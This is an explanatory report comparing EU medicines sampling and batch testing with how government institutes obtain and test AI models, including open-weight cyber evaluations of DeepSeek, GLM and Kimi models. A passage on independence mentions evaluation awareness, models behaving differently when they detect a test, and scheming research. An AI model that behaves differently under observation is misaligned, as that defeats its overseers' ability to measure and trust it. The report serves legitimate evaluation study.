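# Market sampling and developer-granted access in the public testing of AI models

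## What is the difference between taking a sample and being granted access?

Market sampling means taking or buying a product from the ordinary supply chain and testing it without the maker's consent and without letting the maker choose the sample. Medicines inspectors can work this way. Public bodies that test artificial intelligence (AI) models depend mostly on developer-granted access, in which the company that built the model agrees to let them use it and can limit or end that use.

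With medicines, an inspector takes a pack of tablets from a pharmacy shelf and sends it to a public laboratory, where chemists dissolve a few and measure how much active ingredient they contain. The manufacturer does not choose the pack and may not learn of the test until there is a result.

An evaluator at a government AI institute cannot buy an unreleased model, so the developer has to grant access to it. The developer issues temporary credentials, typically a string of characters that works like a password. Until they expire some days or weeks later, the evaluator can send questions and tasks to a model running on computers that the developer controls. American and British government institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model in this way before its release on 5 December 2024. In *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of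 the US Commerce Department, described the testing period as "a limited period of pre-deployment access". The two institutes gave OpenAI their initial findings before the release, according to their technical report, NIST (2024).

### Models, weights and products

The models are neural networks, very large arithmetic procedures that take in text, and often images, and produce text. A network's behavior depends on its weights, usually billions of numbers. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network predicts its training text well, and further training then enables it to answer questions and carry out tasks. The weights are stored as files, and anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model, alter it through further training, or inspect it.

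Few users of the leading commercial models ever have a copy of the model itself. They reach it through a website, an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send inputs to another and receive its outputs. When an evaluator uses an API, their program sends a prompt with credentials. The provider's servers check the credentials, split the prompt into short fragments and run these through the network, which produces a probability for every fragment that could come next. The servers pick one, add it to the text and repeat the calculation until the answer is complete. They then send the answer to the evaluator, while the model's weights stay on the provider's servers.

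A model is also different from the product people use. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study from the London defence think tank RUSI, separates the model, or trained network, from the system that a company builds around it with a user interface, data pipelines and safety filters. One model can be used in many systems, and the risks differ between them. The same network might help children with homework in one app and write software for a bank in another. Each app can have its own system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company places before what the user types.

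Safeguards are measures meant to stop harmful use, and some are part of the model while others operate outside it. Refusal training changes the model's weights so that it declines certain requests. Filters are separate programs that check inputs and outputs, and monitoring searches an account's traffic for signs of misuse. A tester has to know which safeguards are active. If a chatbot declines to explain how to make a poison, its safeguards worked that time, but the refusal is no evidence about whether the model could have given the answer. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, therefore treats breaking safeguards as one way to find out what a model can do.

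### The testing bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its current name on 14 February 2025. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests models before and after release, and assessed 30 of them in its first two years, according to Hurel and colleagues. It has no legal power to make a company share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

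Its American counterpart is part of NIST and has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (*Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which the White House summarised in a *Fact Sheet* (2026). By 28 October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which FedScoop described as "recently renamed" in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). This report calls it CAISI from here on.

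The centre's duties stayed almost the same when it was last renamed. NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the June 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, above all in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

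Private evaluators do similar work. METR, the best known, measures how far AI models can carry out substantial tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend, and Irregular focuses on cybersecurity. None of them has a public authority's powers, so they need the developer's agreement to test an unreleased model, as the government institutes do.

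All these bodies offer a check on the developer's own account of its model. In *Early lessons*, the UK AI Security Institute wrote that the science was too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe, but that they could verify companies' claims and find weaknesses that a developer's own staff had missed.

### An object and a service

A laboratory that buys a pack of tablets has the complete product. It can crush a tablet, dissolve it and test it with any instrument it owns, keep the rest of the pack for a repeat test, or send half to a second laboratory that doubts the result. The manufacturer cannot change those tablets after the sale. US government crash testers also work with the complete product, running a whole car into a wall and measuring what happens to the dummies inside.

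An AI subscription lets the customer send messages to a model and read the replies, while the weights stay on computers that the seller owns or rents. Paying more buys more messages or access to a stronger model, but the customer still doesn't receive a copy of it. Because every calculation runs on the seller's side, the seller can record each question, change the model or its filters between questions, and close the account. A tester can buy anonymously, like the inspector in the pharmacy, but doesn't obtain the model being tested.

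Open-weight models are the exception, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A tester that downloads them has the same files as everyone else and can run them on its own machines, where the developer can't observe the tests. CAISI assessed one such model, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. But the download contains only the model, and a company that offers GLM-5.2 through its own app may add filters and instructions that the tester doesn't have.

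Two matters are therefore separate: whether the tester needs the maker's agreement, and whether the tester ends up holding the thing under test.

| What the tester uses | Must the maker agree? | Does the tester hold the object? |
|---|---|---|
| Tablets taken from a pharmacy | No | Yes |
| Downloaded open-weight model | No, beyond the maker's decision to publish it | Yes |
| Paid subscription or ordinary API account | Only to take on a customer | No |
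| Early access to an unreleased model | Yes | Only if the developer hands over the weights |

The last row covers a wide range. A developer can offer an evaluator far more than a paying customer gets, including unreleased models, versions without safeguards, and the weights. Market sampling of a closed model (one whose weights the developer does not release) provides none of these. So an evaluator who accepts the developer's terms may learn more about a model than one who refuses them, but may also be less independent.

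### Seven questions about independence

UK AISI says independent evaluators have legitimacy because they are free of conflicts of interest, "including in choosing which risks to evaluate for". Choosing risks is one part of independence, and a tester who is free to do that can still be constrained in other parts. Seven questions distinguish these parts.

1. Who chooses what is tested? The choice covers the product, the particular sample or version, and the risks to look for. UK AISI has concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, and within those on misuse, effects on society, autonomous action and the strength of safeguards. Choosing a model is one step and obtaining it is another, and a tester may control the first without controlling the second.

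2. Does the maker know? A manufacturer that knows which pack is going to the laboratory could prepare it. With a hosted model, the provider may know who the tester is from the account, and may be able to read the test questions as they arrive. AI testing adds a complication that tablets do not have, evaluation awareness: a model may be able to tell from the content of a prompt that it is under test, and behave differently as a result, even if nobody at the company is watching.

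3. Is the item what users get? A pack from a pharmacy shelf is what a patient would have taken home. An evaluator with early access often receives a checkpoint, a saved state of a model that is still in development, and the developer may go on training it or add safeguards before release. The two institutes warned in their o1 report that tests on an updated version might produce different findings.

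4. How deeply can the tester examine it? With black-box access the evaluator sees only inputs and outputs. Google's outside testers had this kind of access to a February 2024 checkpoint of its Gemini 1.5 Pro model, for "a number of weeks", in the words of a Google report that miclchen quotes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. White-box access lets the evaluator examine and change the internals: the weights, the activations (the intermediate numbers that the network computes on the way to an answer) and the gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would alter the result. Hurel and colleagues place a grey-box level between the two, where the evaluator might see the probabilities behind each word or train the model further without seeing all of its weights. Outside-the-box access means information about the model, such as its training data,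 the methods used to build it and the developer's own test results. Hurel and colleagues count much of this as part of white-box access, but the two can come apart. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has its internals and may know almost nothing about its training data, while a developer can brief an evaluator on its safeguards and keep the weights to itself.

5. When does the testing happen, and for how long? Pre-deployment testing can inform the decision to release a model, or prompt a repair before anyone outside has used it. Tests after release deal with a product already in people's hands, which is when market sampling normally takes place. UK AISI has argued for testing at several points in a model's life, for instance after a major update or when outsiders discover a new way to draw more out of it. The length of access matters as well. UK AISI's quickest automated tests take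 a few days to run, its standard tier takes one to two weeks, and deep examinations with expert attackers or studies of human users can take several weeks, so a short window rules some tests out before they begin.

6. Who controls publication? The tester may be free to publish everything, or may have to show the developer a draft, leave out confidential details or report to the developer alone. The developer is not the only party that can keep results from the public. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reported in November 2026, and some critics feared that the White House could mute its findings.

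7. Can anyone withdraw the access? No manufacturer can recall the tablets from a laboratory's bench by changing a password, and no developer can delete weights that a tester has already copied to its own disks. Credentials are different, because the developer can cancel them, decline to renew them or never issue any for the next model. UK AISI's early access to new models rests, in the description that Cavanaugh and Camilleri give, on the goodwill of the companies that build them.

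## How do medicines inspectors get their samples?

Every year public laboratories in the European Union test several dozen medicines that are already on sale. The programme covers centrally authorised products, which the European Commission has licensed for sale in all member states at once. Inspectors have a legal power to take the samples, but the manufacturer also takes part in the test. It learns of the test the year before, supplies the test methods and replaces the packs that the inspectors take.

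The European Medicines Agency (EMA) selects which medicines to test and follows up on the results. The European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines & HealthCare (EDQM), part of the Council of Europe, organises the sampling and testing. Inspectors from national medicines authorities collect the packs, and Official Medicines Control Laboratories (OMCLs) test them.

An OMCL is a public laboratory, independent of manufacturers, that a national authority nominates to check medicines. Almost 70 OMCLs in more than 40 countries form a network (Milne, *EU OMCL network experience contributes to method implementation and reduced animal use*, 2025). They work to a common laboratory standard, ISO/IEC 17025, and audit each other. This allows one country's regulator to rely on another's results, which EDQM's *OMCL* page lists among the network's main goals. Some of the laboratories are small, such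 as Denmark's, which had 34 employees in 2025 (Danish Medicines Agency, *Annual OMCL Report 2025*, 2026).

### The power to take samples

Medicines inspectors in the EU get their power to take samples from Article 111 of Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's main law on medicines for people. The article requires national authorities to check that companies obey medicines law. They do this through inspections, "if necessary unannounced", and where appropriate by asking an Official Medicines Control Laboratory (OMCL) to test samples. Inspectors must have the power to inspect manufacturers' premises, examine documents and take samples for independent testing. The article does not require the company's agreement, but the company can comment before the authority adopts its inspection report.

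A directive binds governments, so each member state must write the power into its own law. Danish inspectors, for example, can take samples during an inspection and bring them to the national laboratory. A separate EU regulation makes EMA the coordinator for centrally authorised products, which saves member states from each testing the same medicine, as EMA's *Sampling and Testing of Centrally Authorised Products* (2005) explains. EU law also lets authorities sample many other kinds of product.

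The EU is replacing the 2001 directive. EPTRI, a paediatric research network, reports in *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) that the EU published the successor on 3 December 2026 and that most of the new provisions will apply from December 2028.

In the United States, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enter drug factories and warehouses at reasonable times. An inspector who takes a sample there must leave a receipt, and the FDA must normally give part of the sample to the company if it asks. The company can then run its own analysis and challenge the official one.

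### From the list to the report

Suppose a company sells a tablet with an EU-wide licence and EMA wants to test it in 2027. Under EMA's current procedure, *Sampling and testing of CAPs* (2024), the work starts in 2026, when EMA drafts a list of products. Its scientific committees must adopt the list by July.

In the programme's early years, EMA selected each medicine for testing three years after it was licensed. Since 2009 it has selected medicines by risk. EMA's *20 years of Sampling and Testing of Centrally Authorised Products*, a review of the years 1998 to 2017, describes some of the factors. EMA is more likely to select a medicine if the gap between an effective dose and a harmful one is narrow, the product is unstable, or the manufacturing process is complex. It also considers which patients take the medicine and what earlier inspections and tests found.

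After the committees adopt the list, EMA asks the company to send its specification and test methods to EDQM. The specification lists the properties and limits that regulators approved with the licence, such as how much active ingredient each tablet must contain and how much of an impurity it may contain. EMA also asks the rapporteurs, the experts who led the assessment of the medicine before it was licensed, to recommend which properties the laboratory should test, because they know the product well enough to pick the critical ones.

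In 2027 inspectors in three countries collect the tablets. EDQM picks the countries, considering climate, sales and how much sampling each country already does, and decides how many tablets the laboratory needs. In each country the inspectors take tablets from a single batch, the quantity that a manufacturer makes in one production run, so the laboratory normally receives tablets from three batches. The inspectors should sample as close to the patient as possible, preferably in a retail or hospital pharmacy. They also compare the main information on the label and leaflet with the approved texts.

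The samples then go to EDQM, which passes them to an OMCL. A chemical product such as this tablet goes to one laboratory, while a biological product such as an antibody normally goes to two, because the methods are more complex and the results vary more. The laboratory has 40 working days for the tablet and would have 65 for most biological products.

Chemists often use liquid chromatography to measure the active ingredient. They dissolve a tablet in a measured volume of liquid and pump a little of the solution through a column packed with fine particles. Different substances take different times to pass through, and a detector at the end records a peak for each. The chemists then do the same with a reference standard, a solution with a known amount of the pure ingredient. If the standard contains 10 mg in the same volume and the tablet's peak is 98% as large, the tablet contains 9.8 mg.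 An unexpected peak may indicate an impurity. The laboratory compares each result with the limit in the specification.

EDQM writes a report and sends it to EMA, which forwards it to the rapporteurs and sends the company a copy for comment. The rapporteurs decide what to do. According to the questions and answers in EMA's *Sampling and testing*, most problems lead to further investigation, such as a request for an explanation or an inspection of the factory. The most serious can lead to the product being withdrawn from the market.

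### What the manufacturer supplies and knows

Over the programme's first 20 years, inspectors took most samples from wholesalers or the companies' own warehouses rather than from pharmacies. EMA attributes this to the number of packs the laboratories need, what is in stock, and differences in how national inspectors work. In 2025, Danish inspectors sampled five centrally authorised products for the programme, all at wholesalers.

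The company also knows about the test in advance, because EMA asks for the documents in the year before the sampling. *Sampling and testing of centrally authorised products* (Almasi, 2011) describes an earlier version of the procedure, which gave companies five weeks to reply. EDQM also has the company sign vouchers, usually three for each product. Inspectors give a voucher to whoever supplies the packs, who can exchange it for the same quantity from the manufacturer.

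Besides the methods and the specification, the company sends reference materials, reagents and a "common test sample" from a single batch, according to EMA's *Sampling and testing* page. The 2024 procedure states that the company provides "the samples" and does not mention inspectors. "The samples" probably means the common test sample, because EMA's programme page still assigns market sampling to national authorities.

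The laboratory is therefore checking the company's product with the company's method and the company's reference standard. It must show that it can carry out the method properly, but it does not fully revalidate it. An error in the method could in principle carry over into the official result.

A careful laboratory may catch such an error, as the Danish one did in 2025. Inspectors had asked it to test two products because of signs that their manufacturer was breaking the rules. For one product, the reference standard would not dissolve completely in the prescribed amount of solvent, and the company had validated the method with the same saturated solution. If less of the standard dissolves than the chemists assume, its peak is too small and every tablet appears stronger than it is. The manufacturer's quality control laboratory had already doubled the amount of solvent without the authorities'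 approval. Both products were within their limits, but the company needed to validate the method again.

Some official studies get all their samples from companies rather than from the market. Also in 2025, the Danish laboratory took part in a European study of lenalidomide, a cancer medicine. Six companies supplied 29 finished products and 23 samples of the active ingredient directly, on request. Every sample passed. A company could have misled the laboratory more easily this way than if the packs had come from a wholesaler, because it could choose what to send.

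In the EU-wide programme, the company does not choose or hire the laboratory, and it does not choose the countries or the properties to test. It has no say over which packs an inspector takes from a pharmacy or wholesaler, though it may have some influence when the inspector comes to its own warehouse. EMA funds the programme from the annual fees that all companies pay to keep their licences.

### What the tests have found

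The pilot of 1997–98 covered nine products. By 2017 the yearly number had risen to 58, the total had passed 700, and laboratories had run more than 4,700 tests of individual properties. EMA now typically tests 50 to 60 products a year.

Most results were good. Technical, scientific or regulatory issues arose in 9% of tests on chemical medicines for people and animals, 18% of tests on biological medicines for people, and 25% of tests on veterinary immunological products, which include vaccines. Most of these issues ended with a clarification, and in some cases the company amended its test method. High rates partly reflect difficult or badly described methods. OMCLs told EMA that companies' instructions for veterinary tests were often less detailed than those for human medicines.

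Four cases led to batch recalls. In 2006, the appearance of an injection of somatropin, a growth hormone, did not meet its specification. In 2009, a veterinary antibiotic contained too much impurity. The other two recalls, both in 2017, were of generics, which are copies of medicines whose patents have expired. A generic of meloxicam, an anti-inflammatory, had the wrong pH, a measure of acidity, and a generic of zoledronic acid, a bone medicine, contained an unknown impurity.

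EMA put the generic versions of zoledronic acid through a joint testing campaign, and laboratories in Germany and Portugal tested them. After the laboratories confirmed an impurity, regulators opened a quality defect procedure and then found breaches of manufacturing rules at the factory. These included cross-contamination that affected other medicines made there, although the laboratories had tested only zoledronic acid.

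Even so, sampling finds only a small share of defective medicines. The sampling programme led to four recalls in 20 years. In 2025 alone, EMA received 553 reports of suspected quality defects from all sources and confirmed 167, and companies recalled batches of 11 centrally authorised products, according to EMA's *KEY FIGURES IN 2025*. The recall figures are not directly comparable, because the periods and the number of products on the market differ. Manufacturers have to report defects they discover themselves.

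In 2023, the latest year with results for the whole programme, the regular list had 38 medicines for people and six for animals. Separate projects covered generics, biosimilars (close copies of biological medicines) and packs that independent traders move between EU countries. By the end of the year the laboratories had found one product outside its specification, according to EDQM's *CAP Sampling & Testing Programme*. A much larger voluntary scheme covers medicines that several member states have licensed together. EDQM reports that this scheme completed about 1,300 test projects in 2023, and that 3.4% of them had at least one result outside the specification. Regulators choose many of the products because they look risky, so these figures do not give the failure rate of all medicines on sale.

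In 2025, the Danish laboratory called in 229 finished products for EU and national work combined. It marked 61.8% of its checks "Not OK", but none of these was because an authorised medicine had failed laboratory analysis. Most concerned labelling, followed by documentation. Of eight products that had come through independent traders, two had tamper seals that could be removed without leaving a trace.

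Products outside the medicines system can do far worse. EDQM reports that four laboratories in the OMCL network analysed 344 samples of medical face masks from 113 manufacturers, and 47% failed at least one of four tests. The laboratories received the masks between March 2020 and June 2024, a period that includes the pandemic.

### Vaccines and blood products

Vaccines for people and medicines made from human blood or plasma go through official batch release instead of the yearly sampling programme. A public laboratory checks each batch before sale. Article 114 of the 2001 directive lets each member state decide whether to require this.

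Under EDQM's *EU Administrative Procedure for Official Control Authority Batch Release* (2024), the manufacturer submits the samples itself, together with its production and test records for the batch. The laboratory reviews the records and tests the samples against the licence and the European Pharmacopoeia, Europe's book of quality standards for medicines. It has 60 days from receiving the complete set. If the batch passes, the laboratory issues a certificate that every other member state must recognise. The manufacturer sends the certificate to the authority in each country where it wants to sell the batch, and can start selling if the authority does not object within seven working days.

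The public laboratory generally tests a batch while the manufacturer runs its own release tests, so that patients do not wait longer for the vaccine, according to *Independent control contributes to ensuring vaccine quality*, which Keitel wrote as director of EDQM. This creates a possible loophole, because a manufacturer may withdraw a failing batch before the laboratory has finished, and the failure may then not formally count as non-compliance. To close it, the procedure requires the laboratory to tell the rest of the network about the withdrawal, in case the manufacturer tries to submit the same batch elsewhere.

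Laboratories may also add tests for a while after a manufacturer changes its process or moves to a new site, after patients have adverse reactions, or after a critical inspection report.

Batch release is a much bigger operation than market sampling. In 2023 OMCLs evaluated about 11,900 batches of vaccines and blood products and screened about 12,460 pools of plasma, the raw material for many blood products. The figures come from a chapter of EDQM's annual report, *The European Network of Official Medicines Control Laboratories*. About 320 of the batches were COVID-19 vaccines, down from more than 1,700 the year before.

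Like an AI evaluator with early access, these laboratories receive what the maker decides to give them. But where a country requires batch release, the manufacturer cannot sell the batch there without the certificate. Member states can also take their own samples once a batch is on the market and test it again.

### How much a small sample can detect

Suppose that 5% of the tablets in a large stock are defective and an inspector picks 20 at random. The chance that the first tablet is sound is 0.95. The chance that the first two are both sound is 0.95 × 0.95, and the chance that all 20 are sound is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.36. The inspector therefore has a 64% chance of picking at least one defective tablet. If p is the share of defective units and n is the number of units in the sample, the formula is:

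Chance of at least one defective unit = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 5% of the tablets are defective, an inspector needs a random sample of 59 to have a 95% chance of including at least one defective tablet, and 299 if only 1% are defective.

| Share of units that are defective | 3 units sampled | 20 units sampled | 59 units sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 18% | 45% |
| 5% | 14% | 64% | 95% |
| 20% | 49% | 99% | over 99.9% |

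The formula assumes that the inspector picks at random, that the test never misses a defect, and that one tablet's quality is independent of the next one's. The last assumption is often wrong for medicines. Tablets from one production run share their ingredients and machinery, so a whole batch may be bad. If 5% of batches are bad throughout, testing 20 tablets from one batch is no more likely to find a bad batch than testing one tablet, and the chance of finding one depends on how many batches the inspector samples. With the usual three batches, that chance is only 14%. A fault that affects every batch, such as an error in the manufacturing process, should appear in the first batch tested.

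A 14% chance of discovery may still be enough to deter a company from cutting corners. A hypothetical manufacturer could save €1 million by skipping a purification step, but doing so would spoil 5% of its batches. If discovery would cost it €20 million in recalls, repairs and lost sales, a 14% chance of discovery means an expected loss of about €2.9 million, nearly three times the saving. Over five rounds of sampling, with three batches each time, the chance of at least one bad batch in the samples rises to 54%. Discovery can also affect much more than the product under test, as it did at the factory that made the zoledronic acid.

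Advance notice weakens this effect. A company that receives EMA's request in 2026 knows that its tablet is on the list for 2027, and could take special care with later batches. It can do little about packs that have already left the factory, some of which may still be at wholesalers when the inspectors arrive. The company also cannot learn from the EU list about an unannounced inspection or a test that follows a patient's complaint.

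It is hard to tell from test results how much sampling deters companies from making poor medicines. A low failure rate may mean that companies fear the tests, or that they would have made good medicines anyway.

### What the method depends on

A laboratory can reach a clear verdict because regulators decide what counts as a good tablet before the company sells any. When the meloxicam generic had the wrong pH in 2017, the company could dispute only the measurement, because it had accepted the pH limit as a condition of its licence.

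Laboratories can still learn a good deal about a product without a specification, though less than they could with one. OMCLs also examine suspicious products for police and customs, as EDQM describes, and the makers of those products do not send in methods or reference standards. The laboratories practise on blind samples. In one exercise, 28 of them received four unidentified tablets, and the Danish laboratory correctly identified the substance as doxycycline, an antibiotic, and measured the amount to within 10% of the consensus value. Such tests can show what a product contains, which is enough to justify action if a food supplement contains an undeclared drug, but a laboratory needs to know the permitted limit to find that an authorised medicine has slightly too much of one impurity.

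The sample also has to stay the same long enough for the result to be useful. A tablet in a sealed pack changes slowly, and its specification applies until the expiry date, so a second laboratory can repeat the test weeks later and expect the same result. Testers can't assume that a hosted AI model will stay the same between tests.

The legal power to take samples matters even though companies usually cooperate. EMA says its programme relies on companies' "positive and constructive co-operation", and the laboratories would find testing much harder without the companies' methods and reference materials. But if a company refused to help, inspectors could still take packs of its medicine from a wholesaler. A vaccine manufacturer that withheld samples would not get a certificate for the batch, and could not sell it in any country that requires one.

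## What can a public tester learn by buying or downloading a model like anyone else?

Without asking the developer's permission, a public tester can download an AI model if its weights are published, or otherwise open an account and pay for answers. Downloading is closer to taking a pack of medicine from a pharmacy, and government institutes have done it mainly with Chinese models, which include the strongest open-weight ones. An account gives access to many more models, but their filters are switched on and the tester has to accept the seller's terms.

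### Running a downloaded model

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how staff downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and ran them on cloud servers that CAISI controlled. They sent no questions to Z.ai's own API or to other companies that host the model, so Z.ai could not see the tests.

The testers still had to decide how to run the model. They chose a version that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its customers. They used Z.ai's recommended settings, and for mathematics they added a prompt that Z.ai had published. Without the prompt, scores were 5–10% lower. To rule out mistakes in the setup, CAISI reproduced two results Z.ai had reported, one on graduate-level science and one on competition mathematics. Medicines laboratories also depend on the maker's instructions,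 but Z.ai had made its instructions available to everyone.

CAISI could test safeguards as well as ability. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved writing working attack code and had no openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did. Anyone with the weights can alter them to remove the refusals, so CAISI calls its figures a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

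### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month gap

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Two were not public, which made it much harder for any developer to train a model on the answers. One was PortBench, a benchmark CAISI built in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. The other was a restricted set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

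| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
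| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% |

CAISI combined the scores with an approach based on item response theory, a method from psychological testing. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that:

Chance that the model solves the task = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

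A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI reports ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

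DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released some eight months earlier, so CAISI put it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick the ones on which the model did badly.

However, the single figure doesn't show how the models' results differ by subject. The formula gives each model one general ability, but DeepSeek's model beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and trailed it by 17 points on the abstract puzzles. The figure also depends on the weighting. CAISI gave its five subject areas equal weight, and in this evaluation hacking and abstract reasoning had one benchmark each. If the weights apply to these nine tests alone, those two benchmarks count for two fifths of the result and the three mathematics tests together for one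 fifth. CAISI also estimated the hacking score from a subset of the tasks.

The evidence that the model lagged by more than two months is therefore stronger than the evidence that it lagged by exactly eight. The model fell well short of Opus 4.6 on both non-public tests, which developers have the least opportunity to prepare for.

DeepSeek has also commissioned an outside test of a version called V4 Pro 0813. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek did not review or change the findings, and the two agreed the fee in advance. That arrangement gave Concordia some independence, but the test took place because DeepSeek wanted one, whereas CAISI needed no such agreement for its testing.

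### A second laboratory

Anyone can download the same files, so a second institute can check the first one's findings. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The institute gave each model 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. It also ran them ten times through "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

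On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months before. In the simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. UK AISI concluded that leading open-weight models trailed by four to seven months in hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. It thought its setup slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it had not tuned its methods to each one.

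This gap is smaller than CAISI's eight months, but CAISI's figure covers five subjects and UK AISI's covers only one. The two institutes largely agreed where they measured the same thing. Both found, without needing Z.ai's help, that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to Opus 4.6's.

A tester who needs no permission can also ask questions that a developer might not welcome. In November 2025, CAISI measured how often answers from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. The rate was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and lower still in Spanish and Arabic, so testing only in English would have missed most of the effect.

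In the same evaluation, CAISI found that the model was the most capable yet from a Chinese developer, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It solved 40% of the tasks in Cybench, a hacking benchmark, against 73.5% for GPT-5. To gauge use, CAISI also compared downloads from Hugging Face. A month after release, the model had a tenth as many as DeepSeek R1 had at the same point.

### How a wrong setting can hide an ability

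Even when a model is open-weight, its developer decides when outsiders can begin testing it. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safety controls. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai did this because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

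Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model tries to write code that exploits each flaw, and a grading tool runs the code and awards up to 16 points. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points at first, compared with 2.80 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 reported the results in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

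The testers read the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had never called the grading tool on 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed, together, three settings that controlled whether the model used its reasoning mode and whether it had access to its earlier reasoning. GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34 points, almost 14 times the first result, while GLM-5.2's rose only to 3.37. The institute could not determine how much each setting had contributed.

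Other results support the corrected score. Z.ai had reported about 8.7 points. CAISI published about 9.8, but it counted the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute made only one attempt. For GLM-5.2, the Japanese institute's corrected average was 21.0% of the available points, and CAISI had measured 21.4%.

A model's test score depends on its settings, unlike a test of whether a pharmacist's tablet dissolves. A low score may mean that the tester set the model up badly, and the Japanese institute warned that failing to find an ability does not prove its absence. A developer's help can prevent such errors. Without it, testers have to rely on published instructions, the developer's reported scores and a close reading of the logs.

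This kind of testing is inexpensive. The Japanese institute estimated the cost of running GLM-5.3 on all 41 tasks at $679. Private evaluators can also do it. Irregular had found that GLM-5.2 solved none of the challenges in its CyScenarioBench suite of long attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model.

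### Kimi K3, before the weights were out

UK AISI and CAISI had less freedom when they tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) and updated them in August.

They ran only some of their hacking tests, "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", and did not explain further. CAISI usually bases its overall hacking score on several benchmarks, but it used only ExploitBench for Kimi K3, so the score's margin of error was wider than for other models.

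| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench, full control of the target | 0 of 41 | Not stated | 20 of 41 on average |
| "The Last Ones", average step reached (of 32) | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

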